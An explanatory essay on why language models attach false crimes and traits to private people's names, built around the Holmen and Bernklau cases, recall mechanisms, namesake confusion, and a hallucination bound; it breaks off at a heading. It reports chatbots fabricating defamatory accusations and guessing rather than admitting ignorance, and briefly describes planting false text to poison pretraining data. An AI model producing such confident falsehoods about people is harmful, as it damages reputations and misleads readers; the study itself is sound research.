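# False traits that language models attach to private people's names, and the possible remedies

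## What models have said about private people, and how they come to say anything

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes falsely attach a crime, a character or a life story to a real person's name. Readers can check an error about a celebrity against plenty of correct text. But private individuals have little or no public record, so training text about them is scarce, and a stranger who reads the output may have nothing to check it against.

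An *association* is a model's tendency to connect a person's name with a value of some property, written as (person, property, value). For example, (Marie Curie, profession, physicist) is a true association. A *false association* has a value that is untrue of the real person with that name.

### Holmen and Bernklau

In August 2024, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) reproduced the answer in the complaint it later filed for him. According to the answer, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court had sentenced him to 21 years, the maximum in Norway, for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. None of this happened. Holmen has an ordinary job and no public profile,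 and nobody has ever accused him of a crime.

Some of the details were true, though. Trondheim is his home town, and he has three children, all sons. noyb also called the age gap between the two boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that the ages themselves were correct, which would be a much more specific match, but noyb claimed only the gap. The other matches are less remarkable than they may seem. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a guess for a Norwegian name would fairly often be Trondheim. The number and sex of the children are not separate matches, because a story about a father who kills two sons and attacks a third needs three sons.

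noyb searched newspaper archives for an offender whom ChatGPT might have confused with Holmen and found nobody, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). Two other facts complicate the case. Holmen had made several queries that day, and his brother's name had produced, in noyb's words to the BBC, "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". noyb conceded that the earlier queries could have influenced the answer about the children. Then, after OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, the murder story stopped appearing. When TechCrunch tried the name, ChatGPT at first found no information about him. On a second attempt it produced a Norwegian songwriter with an album called "Honky Tonk Inferno". Nothing in noyb's description of Holmen supports that either.

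Martin Bernklau covered the courts around Tübingen, in southern Germany, for many years. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot to see how the chatbot would pick up articles from his culture blog. Copilot falsely described him as a 54-year-old who had been charged with abusing children and wards and had confessed in court with remorse, as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, and as a swindler of widows. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that it also described him as an unethical mortician who exploited grieving women. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explained that these descriptions all came from defendants in cases Bernklau had reported on. Copilot's output also included his home address and telephone number, and a statement of regret that someone with such a criminal past should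 have a family. The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft but returned a few days later, and Microsoft eventually blocked his name.

The crimes falsely attributed to Bernklau were real, but other people committed them, and his name had appeared alongside them in print. Nobody has found a source for the crimes falsely attributed to Holmen.

### How a model produces a sentence

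Software first cuts text into *tokens*, strings from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Unlike most common words, a rare surname usually has no entry of its own, so the model receives it in pieces that also appear in other people's names and in ordinary words.

The model itself is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. It takes the tokens so far (the *context*) and returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token:

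$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here each $x$ is a token and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The chatbot picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the context, and runs the calculation again. The randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers.

Training sets the weights. Developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch they nudge the weights in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The quantity they push down is the *negative log-likelihood*, or NLL:

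$$\mathrm{NLL}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a string is lower when the model assigns the string a higher probability. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence that resembles the training text can easily have a lower NLL than a true sentence that doesn't. Further rounds of training then adjust the same weights to turn the raw predictor into a chatbot that answers questions.

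Every training document adjusts the same weights in a language model, so whatever the model retains about one person is stored in numbers it also uses for grammar, geography and other people. It has no separate row for each person, as a population register does. A clerk who searches a register for a missing name gets nothing back, and a clerk who spots an error can correct one field.

A model also always produces a next token, whatever name is in the context, because its probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one. A chatbot can answer "I have no information about this person", but that answer too is a string of tokens, and it appears only if training has made it probable after that kind of question.

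The answer about Holmen shows how this mechanism can produce a story. Once the context contained the statement that he had "gained attention due to a tragic event", continuations about deaths, a trial and a shocked community became probable. Once it contained a double murder in Norway, a 21-year sentence became probable too. The mechanism explains the story's coherence well, but not why the answer turned to a tragic event after this particular name.

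### Memorised, inferred from the name, fabricated

Suppose a chatbot's training data contains exactly one text about Torvald Quennerby, a man invented for this example. The text is a newsletter that lists him as treasurer of his sailing club. The chatbot then writes, "Torvald Quennerby is a Norwegian man who is treasurer of his sailing club and who went to prison for arson in 2009."

The treasurer part is *memorised*, because the model learned it from training text about that person. "Norwegian" and "man" are *inferred from the name*, since the model would probably say the same about any Torvald. The arson is *fabricated*, because neither the training text nor the name supports it.

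These labels describe where a statement came from, not whether it is true. The newsletter may be years out of date, which would make the memorised part false. Quennerby may come from Minnesota. A fabricated detail can be right by luck, as Holmen's home town may have been.

Suppose instead that Quennerby once covered an arson trial for his local paper, and the model learned a link between his name and arson but not who did what. "Quennerby went to prison for arson" is still false, but it is now memorised in approximate form, because it goes back to text that contained his name. The reader sees the same sentence in both cases, so a screenshot can't show where it came from.

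### An error in the weights or an error in reading

Many chatbots now run a web search before they answer. The model writes from the retrieved pages placed in its context, so an error can arise without any false association in the weights. The page may be wrong, the search may have returned a page about somebody else, or the model may misstate a correct page.

Some examples from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, involve better-known people. One summary falsely presented the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender, and a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert. Godin reported in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland. The American author James Keene alleges in a lawsuit, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit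 Against Google* (2026), that an Overview falsely said he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. No court has ruled on whether this happened. If it did, a reader who trusted the citation would have wrongly blamed Wikipedia.

Holmen's answer came from a version of ChatGPT that predated the web search feature, so misread search results probably don't explain it. The cause is less clear in Bernklau's case. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, attributed the error to the training data in an article that Nieman Lab republished as *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Thorne argued that Bernklau's court reports were presumably in the training text, so the most probable words to go with his name concern the crimes he covered.

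Misread search results seem to explain Copilot's false claims about Bernklau better than a link in the model's weights does, though commentators often cite his case as the standard example of such a link. Two details in The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) support this explanation. Bernklau said that Copilot had found a play about a mass murderer on his culture blog and had wrongly named him as its author. He also tested Copilot with the name of a criminal judge he knew, and it named the judge as the offender in a case the judge had decided only a few weeks earlier. Developers normally finish training a model months before the public uses it, so Copilot almost certainly found that judgment through search. However, the test concerned the judge rather than Bernklau, and Copilot could have gone wrong through both its search results and its weights.

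### Eight kinds of inaccuracy

Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, proposed a classification of such errors. They based it on documented cases and research on known faults of language models, then expanded it from five dimensions to eight after discussions with experts. The examples below are theirs.

| Dimension | What goes wrong | False output | Truth |
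|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model makes up a fact, sometimes with a made-up reference | A former student accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment | He has no connection with sexual harassment |
| Role | The event is real, but the person has the wrong part in it | A court convicted Brian Hood in an Australian bribery scandal | He was the whistleblower |
| Relation | A real tie between two parties turns into a different tie | Mark Walters was treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation | The foundation gave him an award |
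| Identity | People with the same or similar names merge or swap | One Senator Grundy sat in the US Senate in the 1830s and again around 1930 | There were two senators, a century apart |
| Time | The information is out of date or belongs to another date | A politician acts as Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | She had resigned in February 2023 |
| Location | The place is wrong | Alice lives in the United Kingdom | She lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
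| Context | Information moves to the wrong setting | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line is a song lyric |
| Inference | The model draws an unsupported conclusion or passes a moral judgement | Alice is a woman and therefore a mother | She has no children |

Magnussen and Böhme put Holmen under fact and Bernklau under role. The boundary between dimensions can be fine. An altered relation counts as relation only if some relationship really existed; if the model made up the tie, the error belongs under fact. One output can also fall under several dimensions. Copilot's regret that Bernklau has a family is a moral judgement, so his case arguably belongs under inference too. (That dimension is broader than "inferred from the name": calling Bob cruel is an inference in the taxonomy, whatever his name suggests.)

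The dimensions sort outputs by how they depart from the truth, so a label doesn't establish the cause. A role error suggests that the output drew on text about a real event, but that text could have been in the training data or on a page that the chatbot had just retrieved. An investigator can infer even less from a fact error. Magnussen and Böhme treat the source of the failure as a separate matter and want researchers to specify whether the model failed or the system around it did. On their account, a model that faithfully repeats a false web page has not introduced an inaccuracy.

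### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often language models attach false traits to private people. Magnussen and Böhme searched three collections of AI incidents (the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's incident monitor), noyb's complaints, and the legal and technical literature. They found "very few documented cases" and gave no total. Because there were so few, they had to fill out their taxonomy from general research on model errors, which is why Alice and Bob appear in it.

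The collections don't sample what chatbots produce, so such a small number of cases isn't reassuring. For a case to reach a database, somebody has to query the name, recognise the answer as false, and care enough to make it public. In many of the recorded cases, someone had already complained to the provider or taken legal steps. This selection favours accusations of serious crime over, say, a wrong employer or an invented divorce. It also favours people with an audience. Turley is a law professor, Hood a mayor and Walters a radio host; Holmen is the exception. The person concerned may never see the output if it appears on an employer's or a neighbour's screen. The Register reported that Bernklau hesitated for a long time to go public because doing so would spread the slander further.

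Magnussen and Böhme believe that many more incidents go unreported. That is plausible, but they had no way to measure how many. The documented cases show that models do attach false traits to people's names, and that this can happen to a man with no public profile. They cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody has counted the queries about private people that ended in a correct answer or an "I don't know".

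### A learned link or an invention

There are two competing explanations for a case like Holmen's. One is that the model has *learned a wrong link*, meaning that training left a false association in its weights, which was there before anyone asked and remains after the chatbot stops displaying it. noyb takes roughly this position. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), it welcomed the fact that the chatbot had stopped repeating the murder story, but warned that the incorrect data may remain part of the model and that no one can be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

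On the other view, the model *invents the trait when asked*. Its weights contain general patterns, such as what a short biography looks like and what sort of event makes an unknown Norwegian newsworthy. When a question calls for an answer, the model makes one up from these patterns. A chatbot can therefore give out false information about a person that isn't stored anywhere, as heise online noted in its report on Holmen.

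Both sides accept that the output comes from next-token probabilities determined by the weights, so asking whether a false claim is "in the weights" doesn't separate their positions. It is more useful to ask whether the person's name makes the false claim more probable than comparable names do. If one could measure this in the version of ChatGPT that Holmen used, one could compare the probability of a murder story after his name with the probability after a few hundred other Norwegian names that are equally absent from the training text. A much higher probability for Holmen would suggest that the model had learned something about his name or its pieces. Similar probabilities would mean that the story could as easily have followed any of the other names. An output could also combine the two, with a memorised home town inside a fabricated crime.

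noyb could not run such a comparison. It told the BBC that OpenAI does not answer requests for access to personal data, which leaves outsiders unable to learn what the system contains about anyone. Yet a good deal hangs on the result. If there is a learned link, an auditor can look for it, and engineers have a definite target to remove. If the model invents the crime on demand, they could remove every trace of Holmen from the training data and the next person to ask might still read that he killed his sons.

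## The view that the model has learned a wrong link

True facts about people get into a model's weights through training text, and the simplest explanation of a false trait is that it got there the same way. A model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" because its training text connected her with German. If a court reporter's name often appears next to burglaries in the training text, the model should likewise connect the reporter with burglary. If this explanation is right, researchers can look for false associations with the methods they already use on true facts.

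### How a model recalls a fact

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers (about 30 in the smaller models that researchers often study). The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position, and each layer adds to those numbers. A layer has two main parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and the *MLP*, short for multilayer perceptron, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Much of the model's knowledge about the world seems to be stored in the MLPs' weights.

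Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, summarise the standard account of recall. Applied to the Merkel prompt, it goes like this:

1. Early attention combines the pieces of the name at the position of its last token, the end of "Merkel". Neither "Angela" nor "Merkel" alone picks out the right person.
2. The MLPs in the following layers respond to the combined name by adding attributes of the person at that position, such as German or politician.
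3. Later attention reads out the attribute that the prompt asks for, here the language, and carries it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the second step in simplified form. When "Jordan" follows "Michael", a pattern for Michael Jordan becomes active, and the weights leading out of that pattern add facts about him. A wrong link would add a wrong fact at this point. Whenever the reporter's name came up, the weights would add "burglar" to his attributes, and the model could repeat it when asked about his life.

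*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes two lines of work as the basis of this account. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with the name corrupted so that the model lost the answer, and then restored numbers saved from the first run, one place at a time. If the answer returned, that place had carried the fact. The MLPs at the name's last token stood out. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues blocked attention between positions and checked where this made the answer fail, which helped establish the order of the steps.

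Later work supports the outline. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the blocking experiment and found that information from the name and the question reaches the last position mostly in layers 10 to 20. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that when a prompt asked only for a chemical element's atomic number, the middle layers also carried information about its group in the periodic table, but the later layers carried much less of it.

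The details have held up less well. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the name's last token. Causal tracing can also mislead. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a model that generates text by filling in masked words. Restoring ten layers at once suggested two places of recall, but testing single layers showed that the later place was a sum of many small contributions.

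Hochman and colleagues raise the biggest difficulty. For 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B did, they looked for the smallest set of layers that still produced the answer. In the layers they skipped, they replaced the numbers at the name's position with numbers from a prompt about somebody else. The attribute was usually ready early, around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but several layers, often not adjacent, had to process the name first. In about four out of five cases, a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job, though the researchers can't tell whether the model uses these backups in normal operation. So a link probably isn't stored in one place in the weights, which would make it harder to delete. All these experiments also traced correct answers, and none followed a false trait from a private individual's name to the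 output.

Repetition also affects whether a model links a name to the right attributes. Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The model first learned which values were common overall. It then made no progress on individuals for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it began to connect names with their own attributes. A plausible reason is that a model needs several texts about one person before training can separate that person from the general pattern. This is a difficulty for the view that the model has learned a wrong link about a private individual, whose name may occur once or never in the training data.

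### A name beside somebody else's crime

Some people's names do appear repeatedly, in a role that has nothing to do with guilt. Suppose Wenna Tarrowby, an invented reporter, has her byline on 40 crime stories and appears nowhere else in the training text. Each story opens with "By Wenna Tarrowby" and then gives a different defendant, the charge and the sentence.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a way to count what such text teaches. It estimates the strength of the connection between an item $k$ and something that occurs with it, $t$, as a share:

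$$\pi(t \mid k) = \frac{c_t(k)}{\sum_{j} c_j(k)}$$

Here $c_t(k)$ is the number of times that $t$ occurs with $k$, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Let $k$ be the name of the reporter, Tarrowby, and take two candidates, "convicted" and "reporter". "Convicted" occurs in all 40 stories and "reporter" in none, because her newspaper prints only the byline, so the shares are 40/40 and 0/40. Each defendant appears in one story, so the reporter's name has more connections to crime than any other name in these stories.

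Training has the same bias. Each time Tarrowby's byline appeared, the model could predict the next few hundred words better if it already associated her name with courts and sentencing, so training on 40 stories strengthened that association. Hardly any later word depended on whether she was the reporter or the defendant, so training gave the model little reason to store her role. The word "By" does indicate her role, but it is missing from the question "Who is Wenna Tarrowby?"

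If the model has kept the topic and lost the role, it must fill the role in from elsewhere. Say that 70% of short descriptions of people in crime-related text are about offenders (a made-up figure), and let $q$ be the probability that the role is lost. Then

$$P(\text{offender} \mid \text{Tarrowby}) = 0.7\,q$$

The model calls her a criminal in 70% of its answers if $q = 1$, and in 7% if $q = 0.1$. So co-occurrence favours the wrong role only to the extent that the model fails to retain the right one. A capable model has been trained on millions of bylines and could well learn that Tarrowby is a journalist. No published experiment seems to have measured $q$ for bylines.

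The nearest evidence comes from Zhang, Li and Wu's *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each in ten wordings, then compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that had learned the relation should give "Copperton" a higher probability after the first phrase. The probabilities were almost equal, so the models had mainly learned that the words occur together.

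The 8-billion-parameter Llama answered all the simple questions correctly, but it got only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions right, and 38.8% of questions that required combining two facts. A 70-billion-parameter version did no better, scoring 42.5% and 35.0%. When Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model on text that conveyed the same facts indirectly, so that the right city appeared with the country no more often than wrong cities did, its scores rose to 98.8% and 92.5%.

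A model can therefore associate two words strongly but represent their relationship poorly, as role confusion requires. However, the experiment used 20 pairs of invented facts about countries, cities and animals, and added them after the main training. Ordinary training text is far more varied and may teach roles better. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides some support from ordinary training. It measured how well a simple linear formula mapped a subject to a fact about it. This measure correlated more strongly with how often the two occurred together (r = 0.82) than with how often the subject occurred at all (r = 0.66).

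Models seem to learn very little about a person whose name is one of many beside something famous. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, products and other entities, and counted how many models stated a specific, correct fact that the question didn't reveal. Working researchers scored 0.40 on average. People in the long author lists of two famous AI documents, the GPT-5 system card and the DeepSeek-V3 report, scored 0.09 and 0.10. A byline on 40 separate stories is a much stronger signal than a place on such a list. The score can't detect wrong links, because a fluent biography of the wrong person and an answer of "unknown" both score zero.

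Magnussen and Böhme list real outputs that look like role or relation confusion. One model falsely described a journalist as the wife of a rapper she had interviewed. Another falsely stated that a New York legislator had been accused of sexual harassment, when he had called for another politician to resign over such an accusation. In both cases, there was probably real text that named both people.

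### Two people under one name

A model receives a name as a string of tokens, and the string is the same for two people called John Hemming. Unless the surrounding words distinguish them, the model can apply what it learned about one in training to the other.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. One biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's birth year, 1936, with an American football figure's death year, 1970. Each date is correct for one of the two men, so a checker who takes the facts one at a time finds no error.

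Human raters checked whether each fact in 100 biographies from each of three models was true of anyone with that name, and then whether it was true of the one person the text seemed to describe. Between the first check and the second, the share of facts rated true fell from 94.8% to 78.4% for Llama-13b-chat, whose biographies each seemed to describe one person but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. The share fell only from 98.3% to 92.1% for the ChatGPT of the time, mostly because its biographies made clear that they covered several people. These are old models. The passages were in the context, so the experiment shows that models can merge namesakes in text they are given, but not that they merge them in the weights.

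Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined the inside of the model more directly. They trained four small models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom also had a second biography with a different university or employer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in the answer rose steadily up to layer 40. After that, it fell for people with two biographies and kept rising for people with one. The researchers then amplified 30 of the model's *attention heads*, small units within the attention layers, that favoured the version the model had not given. This changed the answer to the other version in 96% of cases. Across the four models, the rate ranged from 84% to 99%. For conflicts about real people and events, it was 48% to 78%.

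So the model had stored both versions, and it produced the one with the stronger signal for that prompt. This suggests that when a private individual shares a name with an offender, the wording of a question could decide which of them the answer describes. The analogy is imperfect, because the paired biographies differed in only one attribute, so they resemble one person with a contradictory record more than two strangers.

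Common names also seem to blur what models retain. In Li (2026), *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of researchers with unique names, at equal citation counts. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. (People who compile databases have the same trouble. Of four heavily cited researchers whom models strangely failed to recognise, three owed their citations to namesakes in other fields.)

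A model can associate even part of a name with a well-known person. *You are grounded!* (2020) gave the early model GPT-2 XL only a first name, and in all but one case the model supplied a prominent person's surname. Similar names can also interfere with each other. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained a model on facts about invented places such as "Bergadena", a name that combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and the model forgot facts about real cities. The resemblance between the names caused the forgetting, and the answers attached to them made little difference. This result shows a loss of true facts, though, not a transfer of one city's facts to another.

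### False text, including text that someone planted

A model can learn a wrong link most directly from a page that contains the false statement. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

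The researchers trained one set of models on text that included the false posts, a second on corrected versions, and a third on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. Each set had three models, and every model answered the same 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models trained on false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three of 36 after corrected text and one of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to the ten requests that never mentioned arson. The models often repeated the arrest story without the inflated number. If the same happened with a story about an individual, a model could repeat the accusation without the date or the court.

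Outdated text can do similar damage. Suppose 30 websites copy a report of someone's arrest and one prints a short notice that prosecutors dropped the case. Training then has 30 times as many chances to adjust the weights toward the arrest as toward the dropped case. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that repeated false statements in further training moved probability from the right answer to the wrong one and left the model about as certain as before. Repetition has a comparable effect when models use retrieved text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

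In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that clear warnings in a document did little to stop a model from learning its false claims. They wrote documents around six fabricated claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They then trained a large Qwen model on the documents and asked it 50 questions per claim. The model treated the claims as true in 2.5% of its answers before training and 92.4% afterwards. When every document carried prominent statements that the story was fabricated, the figure was still 88.6%. Adding the true version of events reduced it to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", reduced it to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested that way.

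Readers of the authors' summary objected that models learn from ordinary training that Harry Potter is fictional, so the effect may be specific to concentrated training on a single claim. The authors replied that many other documents make it clear that he is fictional. One author recalled that when half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence itself, the denials outweighed the assertions for the more outlandish claims. The reply is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance to a private individual, because probably no page states that a particular accountant has never robbed a bank, whereas thousands report who really won the 100 metres.

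Someone can also plant the false text deliberately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted on other people's web pages can feasibly get into the data that developers use to train models. Together with the bushfire and Olympics results, this makes a planted accusation a realistic threat. But none of these experiments tested the whole sequence, from planting a page about an unknown person to a commercial chatbot repeating it.

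### Bernklau and Holmen

Bernklau's case fits this view well. Copilot falsely attributed to him the crimes of defendants whose trials he had covered, as we would expect from the Tarrowby example. The accusations also varied, whereas confusion with a single criminal namesake would probably have produced only one criminal history. However, Copilot could have confused the roles while reading search results, as it apparently did with the judge. The case is therefore good evidence of role confusion but weaker evidence that the confusion was in the weights.

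Holmen's case fits this view poorly. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, noyb searched newspaper archives and found no connection between his name and any murder case. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that the group also checked other sources and found no real-world basis for the story. A double child murder with a maximum sentence would have been among the biggest Norwegian crime stories of its year, so if a real case lay behind the answer, it should have turned up in the archives.

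That leaves little evidence for any of the four routes. Holmen had not reported on such a case, witnessed one or lost a child in one. When Neowin later asked ChatGPT about him, it mentioned people called Arve Holmen with business interests in Norway, so there are near-namesakes, but it did not connect them with a crime. Nobody has produced a false or malicious page about him. ChatGPT also told different false stories about his brother, which counts against this view because a learned link should keep leading to the same story.

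The search doesn't completely rule out a source, because training text includes forums, fiction and web pages that have since disappeared, none of which newspaper archives cover properly. "Holmen" is also a Norwegian place name, so it may appear in crime reports that have nothing to do with him. But to support the view, someone would have to find such a text or show a difference between his name and other Norwegian names, and so far nobody has done either.

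## The view that the model invents a trait when asked

On this view, a model can invent a trait when it is asked about a person it has no facts on and something makes an answer more probable than "I don't know". This would explain why nobody can find a source for the Holmen story, since the model could have produced it without a false page, a criminal namesake or a byline on a murder report.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. If the model's weights had linked him to a wrong date, it should have favoured that date, so it more likely had no date for him and guessed.

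### Facts without a pattern

Language models rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues proved that ordinary training leads a model to get some facts of this kind wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

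Their proof uses a simplified world. Each question, such as "When is Quennerby's birthday?", has a fixed set of possible answers, and chance picks the right one independently of every other question. There is only one way to write each answer. The training text consists of $N$ examples, each of which gives the right answer to a question or says "I don't know". A question is a *singleton* if exactly one example answers it, and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

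$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability of a wrong answer when questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The term with $N$ allows for chance variation in which examples the training text contains.

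The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicted a 30% chance of rain. The proof uses a weaker kind of calibration, which considers together all the answers to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to those answers and their true total probability in the kind of text it learned from.

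Facts seen only once matter because, by an idea of Alan Turing's, they can be used to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in her net. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, the birthdays that appear only once in the training text give an estimate of how often a question will concern somebody whose birthday the text never gave. The bound would hold even if the model remembered all of those birthdays perfectly, because the errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text.

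Now suppose that the training text gives a birthday 100 million times, and that 20 million of these statements are the only one for the person concerned. Then $\mathrm{sr} = 0.2$, and for a perfectly calibrated model ($\delta = 0$)

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 0.2 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} \;\approx\; 0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$$

If users ask about 1,000 people in the same proportions, the model should give at least 180 wrong birthdays on average. With $\delta = 0.1$, the minimum drops to 80. With only 1,000 training examples, the term with $N$ would be about 2.4, so the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing. These proportions give more weight to people whom the text mentions often. A thousand people from a population register would include many more whom the text never mentions, so a guessing model would do worse.

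A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about everyone missing from its training text. But if that text usually contains a date and rarely an admission of ignorance, such a model would be badly calibrated. Ordinary training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model that gives its most likely answers too much or too little probability could lower its NLL by rescaling those probabilities. Later training can undo this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before later training and much less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies more to a model before this stage than to a finished chatbot such as the one Holmen used. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that such errors are inevitable.

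Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once in its training text. The argument therefore fits a private individual much better than a mayor or a radio host.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound experimentally. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of facts about films. As the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This rise is half what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also increased, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

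They then further trained four small language models on made-up biographies and found that the models again invented less when fewer facts appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut invention by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, but also made it overconfident. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased invention, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

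### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train the raw predictor further, partly to stop it from making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests for comparing models undermine this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average, which beats "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guessed at random would score about 3 points and make about 997 false statements, yet it would rank above a model that declined every time and scored zero.

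Nine of the ten popular tests examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with invented details.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs nine points, and the 1,000 random birthdays would lose the model almost 9,000. In a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this kind of scoring an open rubric.

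The argument gives developers a reason to tolerate guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from these tests. The proposed penalty would also be the same for every mistake, whether the model invents a murder conviction or gets a birthday wrong, because Kalai and colleagues consider penalties that reflect real harm impractical.

### How a model declines, and how that fails

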